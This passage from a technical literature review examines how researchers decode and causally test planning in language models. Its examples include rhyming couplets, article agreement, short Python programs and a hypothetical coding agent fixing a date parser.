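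One remedy is to stop scoring at the first result the agent could not have expected, though in a coding task that may leave only an action or two to score. Another is to repeat the run with a faked tool result that shows a failure in the parser. If the agent then opens `dates.py`, the decoded plan was right as a conditional prediction. This requires an extra run for each surprise and a fake result consistent with the rest of the files.

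An agent's behaviour can differ from its plan even when the plan can be read directly, without decoding. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained MuZero on Sokoban and treated the line of play its search had visited most as its plan. A predictor given this plan got all of the next five actions right 87% of the time, compared with 40% for one given only the current board and action. Some of the remaining 13% will be the predictor's own errors, but MuZero also searches again at every move and may settle on a different line, even when nothing unexpected happens on the board.

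### Several futures from one state

A language model usually samples each token from its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt and activations can lead to many different runs. Suppose the agent edits the parser in 60% of runs, edits the test in 30% and asks the user a question in 10%. When scored on single runs, a decoder that always answers "edits the parser" is right 60% of the time. That score looks mediocre, but no decoder that reads only the activations at the end of the prompt can do better.

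One way to score a decoder is to run the agent many times and compare the decoder's predictions with how often each outcome occurs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does this for a single number, training probes to predict a model's expected success rate as well as its success in particular runs. In *Context-Answer Metamodels* (2026), He and Jiralerspong try to forecast a whole distribution. They sampled four answers to each of 500,000 prompts from Qwen3.5-9B and averaged the activations over each answer. Their networks used only the activations on the prompt to predict these averages and how much they vary.

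One version ranked prompts by how variable their answers were. Its ranking had a correlation with the actual ranking of 0.83 on new chat prompts, where 1 is perfect, and 0.61 on a separate collection of prompts that elicit odd behaviour. It overestimated the variance by 53% on the chat prompts and 96% on the others. This can help identify prompts on which a model is unpredictable, but it isn't plan decoding, because averaging over an answer discards the order of events, so "test, then edit" could look much the same as "edit, then test".

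Proportions also do not show what the agent had planned. A 60–30 split may mean that the activations contain two plans with different weights, or that they contain no plan and a word the model happens to pick early in its reasoning determines the outcome.

### Attributes of a response that hasn't been written

Later behaviour also has the opposite problem, because much of it is predictable without any plan. The model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 is the extreme case, and less extreme cases are harder to recognise.

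In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small non-linear probes to predict six attributes of a model's response from its activations at the end of the prompt. The attributes were the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal that would appear in a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether the answer would be correct, and whether the model would take the factually right side on a claim. The probes beat random guessing on the classification tasks, and their predictions of length and step count correlated with the real values. They also worked, though less well, on a second dataset for the same task, and they predicted response length far better than the models did when asked. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of the response as soon as they have read the prompt.

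But several of these attributes follow from the prompt. Like the probes that predict a failed run, these probes may only detect that a task is hard, since hard problems take more steps and lead to more wrong answers. The study took its labels from one response per prompt, generated by always choosing the most probable token, so it avoids the problem that a prompt can lead to several different responses. Dong and colleagues suggest averaging over samples or predicting distributions as next steps. They leave open whether the decoded information influences the response.

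In an appendix to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen tested that influence for the animal task. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal. Their probe for the four most common animals worked about as well as the original on Llama-3-8B, with an F1 of 0.6 to 0.7. They then paired each prompt with a second prompt that had led to a different animal, and copied the second prompt's last-token activations into the first at every layer. If those activations had determined which animal the model wrote, it should have written the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they patched, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

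The patch worked better on Llama-3-8B, the only one of these models that Dong and colleagues had also used. It also left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the model could still attend to the original first sentence and choose an animal to suit it. That fits a simple explanation of the probe's success, which is that the story's setting makes some animals more likely and the probe picks up the setting. Hanna and Ameisen add that the words before the animal are generic. "Small, curious" describes a squirrel as well as a fox, so the model had little to prepare. The experiment doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, but it shows that the probe's score isn't evidence for one.

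### Controls for predictable futures

A decoder that predicts later behaviour therefore needs better comparisons than random guessing. The most important is again a text-only predictor, and Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, show how much such a predictor can achieve. They trained copies of a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, to read one finished run of the original model and forecast how often another run would give the same answer and how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer. They obtained the labels by running the original model ten times on each version of a prompt. The scores below are rank correlations between the forecasts and these labels.

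| Forecaster | Same answer again | Effect of removing part of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full version, reads the whole run | 0.568 | 0.723 |
| Reads only the prompt | 0.348 | 0.567 |
| Full version of the same design, starting from random weights | 0.477 | 0.534 |
| Original model unchanged, with only a small output network trained | 0.475 | 0.245 |

A forecaster given only the prompt achieves most of the improvement over chance on the second task and more than half of it on the first. The forecaster in the last row is the most like a probe, because it reads the original model's activations. Its score of 0.475 is better than chance, but a network that began with random weights and learned from the text of the runs did just as well, so the score is not good evidence that the activations hold information about the model's consistency. Tests of a plan decoder could use this control alongside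 the one Jenner and colleagues used, a probe on a randomly initialised Leela.

He and Jiralerspong ran an even more demanding control, although they present it as a strength of their method. They forecast the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B and of Google's Gemma 4 12B from the prompt activations of an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The forecasts were nearly as accurate as those made from each model's own activations. Qwen2.5's activations can't contain Gemma's plan, so most of the forecast must come from what the prompt makes likely. A plan decoder trained on an agent's own activations should therefore beat the same decoder trained on another model's activations. This test is a little unfair, since two competent models may independently form the same plan for a routine bug, but if a decoder never passes it, the researcher has learned nothing specific to the agent from that decoder.

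A probe can also score well by predicting common tokens, as it could in Sokoban by predicting the common "never" label. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trains linear probes to predict future tokens and compares them with a baseline that uses only token frequencies. It also runs the probes on ordinary text as a negative control, where they shouldn't find planning.

Finally, the test tasks should be of a kind the decoder hasn't trained on. When Levy and colleagues trained their consistency forecaster on factual claims and maths problems and tested it on logic puzzles, the correlation was 0.005. It rose to 0.438 after at most about 600 steps of further training on the puzzles. A plan decoder could have the same weakness, and training and testing it only on bug fixes wouldn't reveal it.

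### Measuring shared information

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, try to do without a trained predictor. They ask how much the activations on the prompt have in common, statistically, with the activations from which the model later picks each token:

1. They record the activations at every prompt token, in all layers but the last.
2. A compression network replaces this whole block with one of 256 codes. Its training objective is to rebuild the activations from the code, so it never receives the later tokens as a target.
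3. A second compression network assigns one of 64 codes to the last-layer activation behind each later token.
4. They count how often each pair of codes occurs together across the dataset.

From the counts they estimate the mutual information between the prompt code *A* and the later code *B*:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ<sub>*a*,*b*</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) log<sub>2</sub> [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

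If *A* and *B* each take two equally common values and always match, only two pairs occur, each with probability 1/2. Each pair contributes ½ log<sub>2</sub>(½ ÷ ¼) = ½, so the total is 1 bit. If *A* and *B* are independent, every logarithm is zero, so the total is 0 bits.

This measure rules out the model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6, because the later codes never vary and the mutual information is therefore zero, but it can't rule out a model that adds two to whatever number the prompt contains. With eight equally likely starting numbers, the prompt could share 3 bits of information with every later token even though the model isn't planning.

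Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers on each task. In an artificial language with mostly local grammar rules, the shared information fell by the tenth token ahead to about a fifth of the largest value in that experiment. It didn't fade this way in a path-finding task, where the model reads a shuffled list of connections between numbered nodes and writes a path from node 1 to node 2. On short paths with two intermediate nodes, the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first. The researchers conclude that the planning horizon depends on the task, and say that the path-finding pattern resembles working backwards from the goal.

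The result may have a simpler explanation. In the short task, the goal has exactly two neighbours, both on correct paths, while the start also connects to two dead-end routes. A model can therefore find a correct node next to the goal by checking which nodes appear beside "2" (the goal) in the list, without working out a route. The researchers mention the lower uncertainty about that node as a likely reason.

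They also tested whether the activations hold routes the model doesn't take. Each graph has two correct paths. For the problems the model solved, they divided the information the activations share with the unused correct path by the information the activations share with a dead end.

| Training objective | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: solved | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
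| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the prompt activations distinguish the unused path from a dead end. The drop in the ratio from short to long paths is harder to interpret, because the calculation used one code for the whole path when paths were short and an average over single nodes when they were long. A high ratio also does not show that the model compared the two routes. To find any path, the model may first have to mark which nodes connect to the goal, and that would mark both correct paths.

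Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes a similar objection and shows how hard it is to design a test that avoids the problem. In small symbolic worlds, a language model picked one option, and a probe tried to decode what would have followed an option it hadn't picked. In the main test, the probe was right on 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that received only the text and the model's choice. A follow-up had a different problem, because a probe that can identify the chosen option may get the unchosen one by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which the choice and the vectors for the candidates were identical, and only the continuation of the unchosen options differed. A decoder with no information about that difference can be right in at most half of such worlds. The probe was right in 52.1%, which is indistinguishable from chance. Sion notes that the model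 may still represent alternatives that this probe didn't find.

The main limit of the mutual-information method for plan decoding is that it gives only an average over a whole dataset for each distance ahead, so it can't show what an agent is about to do in a particular run. The codes are also coarse. On short paths they reduce about 591,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, or 8 bits, while a plan of ten calls chosen from five tools can take 23 bits. In tests on artificial data, estimates from the codes ranked strong and weak relationships correctly, but their absolute values mean little. The compression also keeps whatever helps to rebuild the activations, so it could discard a plan that accounts for only a small part of them.

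Ustaomeroglu and colleagues applied the method to ordinary web text, but only to locate information about upcoming tokens, which was mostly in the late layers and the most recent part of the prompt. They didn't measure a planning horizon in that text, so the results on horizon and alternatives come entirely from small models trained on artificial tasks.

### Running a copy of the agent

A more direct way to predict an agent's behaviour is to run a copy of it and observe what it does. Chung and colleagues compared this with reading the agent's internals in Sokoban. They trained a separate network to imitate the game, ran each agent in it for five steps, and gave the resulting moves to a predictor. For the DRC, and for an agent with no sign of planning, this worked better than giving the predictor MuZero's own plan. The DRC's activations helped only moderately, but the predictor had to name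 the next five actions, and Bush and colleagues later found that this kind of label suits that network poorly.

The advantage depended on an accurate imitation of the game. Chung and colleagues made the imitation worse by shrinking the network that produced it, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with standing still, or displaying the player slightly out of place. Accuracy then generally fell more for simulation than for explicit plans. A plan can still be useful despite errors in the imagined board, but a simulated agent that meets an impossible board may do something it would never do in the game.

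Simulation can also predict events that the agent has no reason to represent. In another test, the predictor had to predict whether the agent would step on a square that the researchers had painted blue. The DRC's activations didn't help, probably because the colour didn't affect its reward, but simulation predicted the event very well.

Simulation can be nearly exact for a coding agent because its environment is software. A researcher can copy the files, start the agent from the same prompt and let it use real tools. Websites, users and other agents are harder to copy. A language model could simulate them, but *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) finds that errors in such simulations accumulate with each step, especially when other people's actions are unknown. In that paper, fine-tuned models forecast the situation 24 hours ahead more accurately when they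 predicted it directly than when they simulated the steps in between.

The closest later comparison on language models, by Levy and colleagues, tests how well methods that use less compute approximate the results of rerunning the model. On a second model, Qwen3.5-2B, their trained forecaster predicted how often a rerun would repeat the answer with a rank correlation of 0.740. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same run as text, reached 0.224 and 0.267, and a simple measure based on the final answer's probability reached 0.206. The forecaster needs one pass over an existing run, while an estimate from reruns needs several new runs of up to thousands of tokens each. But it predicts how stable an answer is, not a sequence of actions, and it can't start until the first run has finished.

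Rare behaviour takes many reruns to observe. If an agent deletes a log file in 1% of runs, 100 copies have a 63% chance of showing it at least once, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. Reruns also show only what the agent does. If three copies out of ten delete the file, the researcher can't tell whether those three planned to delete it from the start or reacted to something they found in it. A decoder that read the plan before the agent opened the file could distinguish these cases, and the reruns could supply its training labels.

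## Testing whether a language model uses a decoded plan

To show that the Sokoban network uses its plan, Bush and colleagues edited the plan and checked whether the agent took a route it would otherwise have avoided. This test has no obvious equivalent for a coding agent, so researchers have used simpler tasks in which a language model may have to prepare for something it will write later. Most of these tasks involve rhymes or grammatical agreement.

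In a rhyming couplet, the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, which a program can check with a pronouncing dictionary. The earlier words in the second line have to lead up to the rhyme for the line to make sense. Agreement between an article and the next word works over a shorter distance. A model should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next, and "a" if it is going to write "doctor". In both tasks, researchers can change the supposed plan and look for effects on the earlier words as well as on the planned word. The animal stories didn't allow this test because the words before the animal were generic.

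### A rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In their main example, a couplet about a carrot, Haiku rhymed "grab it" with "like a starving rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same couplet to test natural language autoencoders.

The researchers trained a transcoder, a network that replaces the model's MLPs and uses features that are usually inactive and often easy to interpret, and traced which of its 30 million features had led to "rabbit". Some of the most important were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit",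 and the "rabbit" features later made that word more likely at the end of the line.

The "rabbit" features also influenced the word "like" by promoting features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model instead wrote a line ending in "habit", such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

In another test, they suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature from a different poem at each token in turn. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break. They then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. The injected word didn't have to rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The model would be very unlikely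 to choose that ending by itself, much as the Sokoban agent would not have chosen the longer corridor. Some of the other lines led up to the injected word less naturally. One about a bot ended "who tried to be helpful and green", where the last word looks tacked on.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment, and later studies have used open models.

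### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Hanna and Ameisen, turns these experiments into a definition. A model plans for a later word or concept only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word or concept at least two tokens later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the planned one fit.

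A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. It may represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so it isn't choosing that word to prepare for "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Of their 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 353 require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

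The smaller models failed even though they could work out what came later. In a second task, where 4 of 5 dogs had left, they gave the right number but the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

To look for the mechanism, the researchers used one transcoder for each of the model's MLPs. For an MLP input *h*, the transcoder computes

*z* = *f*(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

MLP output ≈ *W*<sub>dec</sub> *z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

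where *f* sets negative values to zero and the *W*s and *b*s are learned weights. The vector *z* has 163,840 entries, most of them zero on any given input, and each entry is one feature. With the model's attention weights held fixed, the researchers could calculate how much each feature directly contributes to every later feature and to the output. In the example about financial records, features for accounting activate features that promote "an".

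They counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the word "is" and was clearly related to the planned noun. Related meant that the feature made the noun more likely, or that the noun appeared in at least five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. The researchers then made two kinds of edit:

1. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set its planning features to zero. This made "an" less likely.
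2. Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied the planning features by five. This made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models, which often get it wrong. Boosting random features did not help.

Neither edit had much effect when the right article was "a", which the models tend to write by default.

A feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features so that the planning features could only act on the output directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but Hanna and Ameisen argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found a similar mechanism.

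This is good evidence of planning, but only over the shortest distance the definition allows, because the planned word comes right after the article. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of agreement. For the Spanish articles "el" and "la", the researchers found few planning features, and editing those features had little effect.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning in couplets, which require it over a longer distance. The 14B model completed about 60% of couplets with an exact rhyme, but it typically showed no sign of preparing the rhyme when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, which provided the sound to match.

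The researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so these features influence the ending. The words before it also changed more than random sampling would explain.

The researchers tested whether the changed words led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word from both the original and the edited second line, then had the model complete each one with the edit still active. If the edited line led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it than after the original. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after both lines.

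The models did show signs of planning over a few words. In some of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in the openings of children's stories sometimes led the models to build a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even for the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and adapted the phrase to it.

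### Readable in three families, used in one model

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui distinguish between information a probe can read and information the model uses. They studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

As a control, they first trained linear probes on 1,000 passages of ordinary text to predict the token a model would write a given number of positions later. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens it was no better than guessing from word frequencies.

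In the couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the break predicted it far better than the eight-token probes did on ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, the probes at the break also did better than probes on the first words of the second line, although those words are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the performance gap between probes at the break and probes at the next token grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model.

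This doesn't establish a plan because, as Ma and Rui note, attention may copy the sound of the first line's last word to the line break without any later computation using it from there. A probe could then guess "night" from the copied sound of "fright". The control on ordinary text doesn't exclude this, since ordinary text has no rhyme word to copy. The probes are also very large for so little data. The probe for Qwen3-32B has about 778 million weights (151,936 possible tokens times 5,120 numbers per activation) and was trained on 1,000 couplets.

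The patching experiment is more informative. Ma and Rui paired first lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activation at one token and one layer from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, then counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". Because the words are so close in meaning, a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme.

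Patching the rhyme word worked in every family, except in the smallest Qwen models. Patching the line break had a clear effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where patching at layer 33 of 62 produced the other rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In that model, the effect of patching the rhyme word dropped at around layer 30, just as the effect of patching the line break rose, which suggests that the model moves the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. Replacing the line break's activations in all layers at once produced the other rhyme in 67% of samples in Gemma-3-27B and in at most 7% in every other model.

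A decoder applied at the line break would therefore predict the rhyme fairly well in all three families, but in two of them, editing what it decodes would hardly change the rhyme. Similarly, a probe can decode chess solutions that Leela overrides, so decoding a solution doesn't show what the network will play.

The researchers also traced how the information reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single attention head had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads by their attention weight from the line break to the rhyme word and patched the top heads together. Patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five produced the other rhyme in 46% of samples. A stricter test, which changed only what those heads received from the rhyme word, produced the other rhyme in 57% of samples, or 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Patching random sets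 of heads had no effect.

These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 varied from 40% to 90% across pairs. The overall pattern was the same in a larger steering experiment. Steering at the line break succeeded 85% to 95% of the time in Gemma-3-27B but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, and their patching prompts already contained the first few words of the second line. They therefore tested forward planning but not backward planning, even in Gemma-3-27B.

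### Steering the end of the line in 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the much broader conclusion that this kind of planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as one billion parameters. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

For each of ten rhyme sounds, researchers averaged the activations over 85 first lines that ended in that sound. They multiplied the difference between two averages by 1.5 to get a steering vector, which they added at a single token. Steering at the rhyme word worked in all 23 models. All but two of the models, both among the weakest at rhyming, produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

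In one example, Gemma2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a finished couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every". If it still tends to choose "trick" or another word with the same sound, the earlier words in the line must have been leading to that sound. All the models restored the original sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

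This is the best evidence of backward planning in small open models, because the model gets no help from the first line or the steering vector when it supplies the last word. But the vector may encode meaning as well as sound. It comes from lines that end in words such as "light" and "night", so it could make the model write about light in general. "Light" would then be a natural ending even if the model had planned no rhyme. Ma and Rui's pairs of near-synonyms largely avoid this problem, and combining them with the test for restored endings would make a stronger experiment.

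Maar and colleagues found similar effects in answers to questions. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" at the end of a question made "an" less common and "a" more common before the noun, and this pattern held across the 23 models. In a small test, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 had been lost, and began the answer with "Now there". Steering towards an answer of one made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector must have changed more than the verb. However, this was one of the more successful prompts, and on most others the number stayed the same.

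### Planning in short programs

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used sparse autoencoders to look for planning in Gemma-2-2B, in code as well as poetry. They count a feature as planning for a later token if it promotes that token and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

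Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the test. Features for "habit" mattered only just before the model wrote the word, so the model appears to have improvised.

The researchers then took 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned version of the model could solve. They classified 13 as involving planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. In one planning case, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires the expression `x[1]`. When the model was about to write the comma after `sorted(marks`, features for the later "1" were already active. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests. The comma is like the article "an" because it is useful only if the sorting rule follows.

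The base model, which has had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it promoted both the right token and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one led it to the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning that already exists. That fits their examples, but the planning problems may simply have been harder. Hanna and Ameisen's results were mixed, with base models slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an" and instruction-tuned models much better at choosing between "is" and "are".

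One of the coding examples also shows that a feature can pass the causal test without being a plan. The task was to compute a tetrahedral number, using a formula that contains a "2". The earliest feature that counted as planning for this "2" was active at the word "find" in "Write a function to find", before the words that specify what to find. A token's vector can't depend on later words, so this feature can't have held a plan for the formula. Suppressing it changed the program, but it must have done so in some other way.

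### Where the disagreement comes from

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Finding for couplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | Planned words in about half of the poems |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | Forward planning, but little backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Rhyme word and line break | Line break used only in Gemma-3-27B |
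| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Rhyme word and line break | Forward and backward planning in all models |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Any earlier token | Improvisation in the carrot couplet |

Much of the disagreement comes from where the edit is made. Ma and Rui's results agree well with those of Maar and colleagues on the models both groups tested. Editing the rhyme word works in almost all of them, while editing the line break works in the 27B Gemma model but fails in Qwen3 and Llama. The two groups differ mainly in how they interpret the effect of editing the rhyme word.

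Maar and colleagues argue that steering a position could not predictably change the later rhyme unless that position held a representation of the plan. But steering the rhyme word at the end of the first line would also work on a model that improvises. Such a model might do nothing about the rhyme until the last word of the second line, then attend back to the first line for the sound. If the researcher has steered "brick" to look like "rain", the model will find the sound of "rain" there and might write "train". Patching the grid tokens in the grid experiment had the same weakness. An effect from steering the line break is better evidence, because a line break has no sound of its own and the model must have moved the information there.

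The lack of an effect at the line break is harder to interpret because the edit leaves the original rhyme word in place, and later tokens can still attend to it. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either the rhyme word or the line break in Gemma3 27B, the model still rhymed well, but it did not when they blocked both. They ran this test only on Gemma3 27B. Running it on Qwen3-32B would show whether that model can use the line break to rhyme when the rhyme word is unavailable.

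Differences in definitions and tests explain more of the disagreement about backward planning than the choice of models does. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models, and so did Maar and colleagues, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. Hanna and Ameisen kept the edit active while the model supplied the last word. The edit alone may have been enough to produce the new rhyme, leaving little for the earlier words to contribute. Maar and colleagues removed both the edit and the first line, so their test could detect even a small contribution from the earlier words.

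However, their test doesn't show when the preparation began. A model that starts preparing only when it writes "in the" before "night" would still score above chance. Such late preparation fits the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. It also fits two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that, in four examples, carried most of the steering effect into the second line and mattered mainly towards the end of that line. Most likely, small open models often prepare the last few words of a line but seldom the whole line.

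Size alone doesn't explain the remaining differences between models, because steering at the line break works in Gemma2 9B, while edits there barely affect Llama-3.1-70B. The models may also differ in what they plan. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words in Haiku, but when Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "light" and "night", they shifted the probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The smaller model may mostly represent a sound and choose the word later. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and several measures of planning rose with scale, so today's strongest models may plan further ahead.

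### What replaces the board

In Sokoban, the researchers knew where to make the edit because each square has its own vector. In a couplet, the poem's form narrows the search to two or three tokens at the end of the first line, but the researcher still has to try dozens of layers, and the right token differs between models. Someone who edited only the line break in Qwen3 could wrongly conclude that no representation of the rhyme affects the model's output.

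The Sokoban researchers also knew which longer route to look for. In a couplet, the alternative is a rhyme or a word that the model would hardly ever choose, such as "green" after "light". Researchers can check the ending with a dictionary, but many second lines could lead to it, so there is no single correct line for comparison. They have to judge the earlier words statistically. Maar and colleagues generated 1,000 couplets for each pair of rhyme sounds.

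One advantage of testing language models is that a random disturbance is unlikely to produce one particular rhyme, whereas in Sokoban even random vectors sometimes sent the agent down the long path. When Ma and Rui replaced the rhyme word's activation with zeros or with an activation from an unrelated sentence, the model almost never produced the other rhyme.

Redirecting a box in Sokoban changed more of the model's behavior than steering at Gemma's line break, although their best success rates look similar (80.6% and 85% to 95%). The Sokoban edit changed a whole route, including where the agent had to stand to push the box, while success in the couplets requires only one word with the right sound.

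### From one word to a sequence of actions

The blog post *axes of planning in llms partial lit review* lists several ways plans can differ, including how far ahead they reach, how specific they are, how many options the model considers and how many steps depend on one another. A planned rhyme scores low on most of these. It reaches about eight tokens ahead, specifies a word or just a sound, and may involve two candidates, such as "rabbit" and "habit". The plan to fix the date parser would have to span several tool calls and hundreds of tokens, with its steps in a workable order.

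A plan for ten tool calls, each to one of five tools, can also contain more information (up to about 23 bits) than a choice among ten rhyme sounds (log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.3 bits) or between "a" and "an" (at most 1 bit).

None of these five studies shows that a model represents the order of several future actions. "Rabbit" and "habit" are alternatives for the same position, not successive steps. Code may offer a way to extend the tests. A Python program that uses the `re` module to remove extra spaces must first import it, usually at the top of the file. If the model plans the later call before writing the import, suppressing its representation of the call should remove the import, and adding that representation during a different task should make the import appear. This would extend the range of the a/an test from one word to perhaps hundreds of tokens, but it would still test only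 one dependency.

Tool calls raise a further problem because a coding agent receives new text after every call and can work out its next step again from the original request. A model writing a rhyme receives no new outside text between the line break and the rhyme. In a coding agent, an edit at the end of the request might change the plan there and still have no effect three calls later. Researchers could repeat the edit before every call, as Bush and colleagues did at every step in Sokoban, but it would then be hard to tell whether they had changed a plan or pushed the agent towards each action separately.

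Researchers could use the backward condition to test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, by editing its activations to represent changing the test instead of the parser. An agent that plans should then open the test file first, even if the edit does not directly promote opening that file. To rule out a direct effect, the researchers could freeze the intermediate features, as Hanna and Ameisen did for "an", and check that the agent no longer opens the test file.
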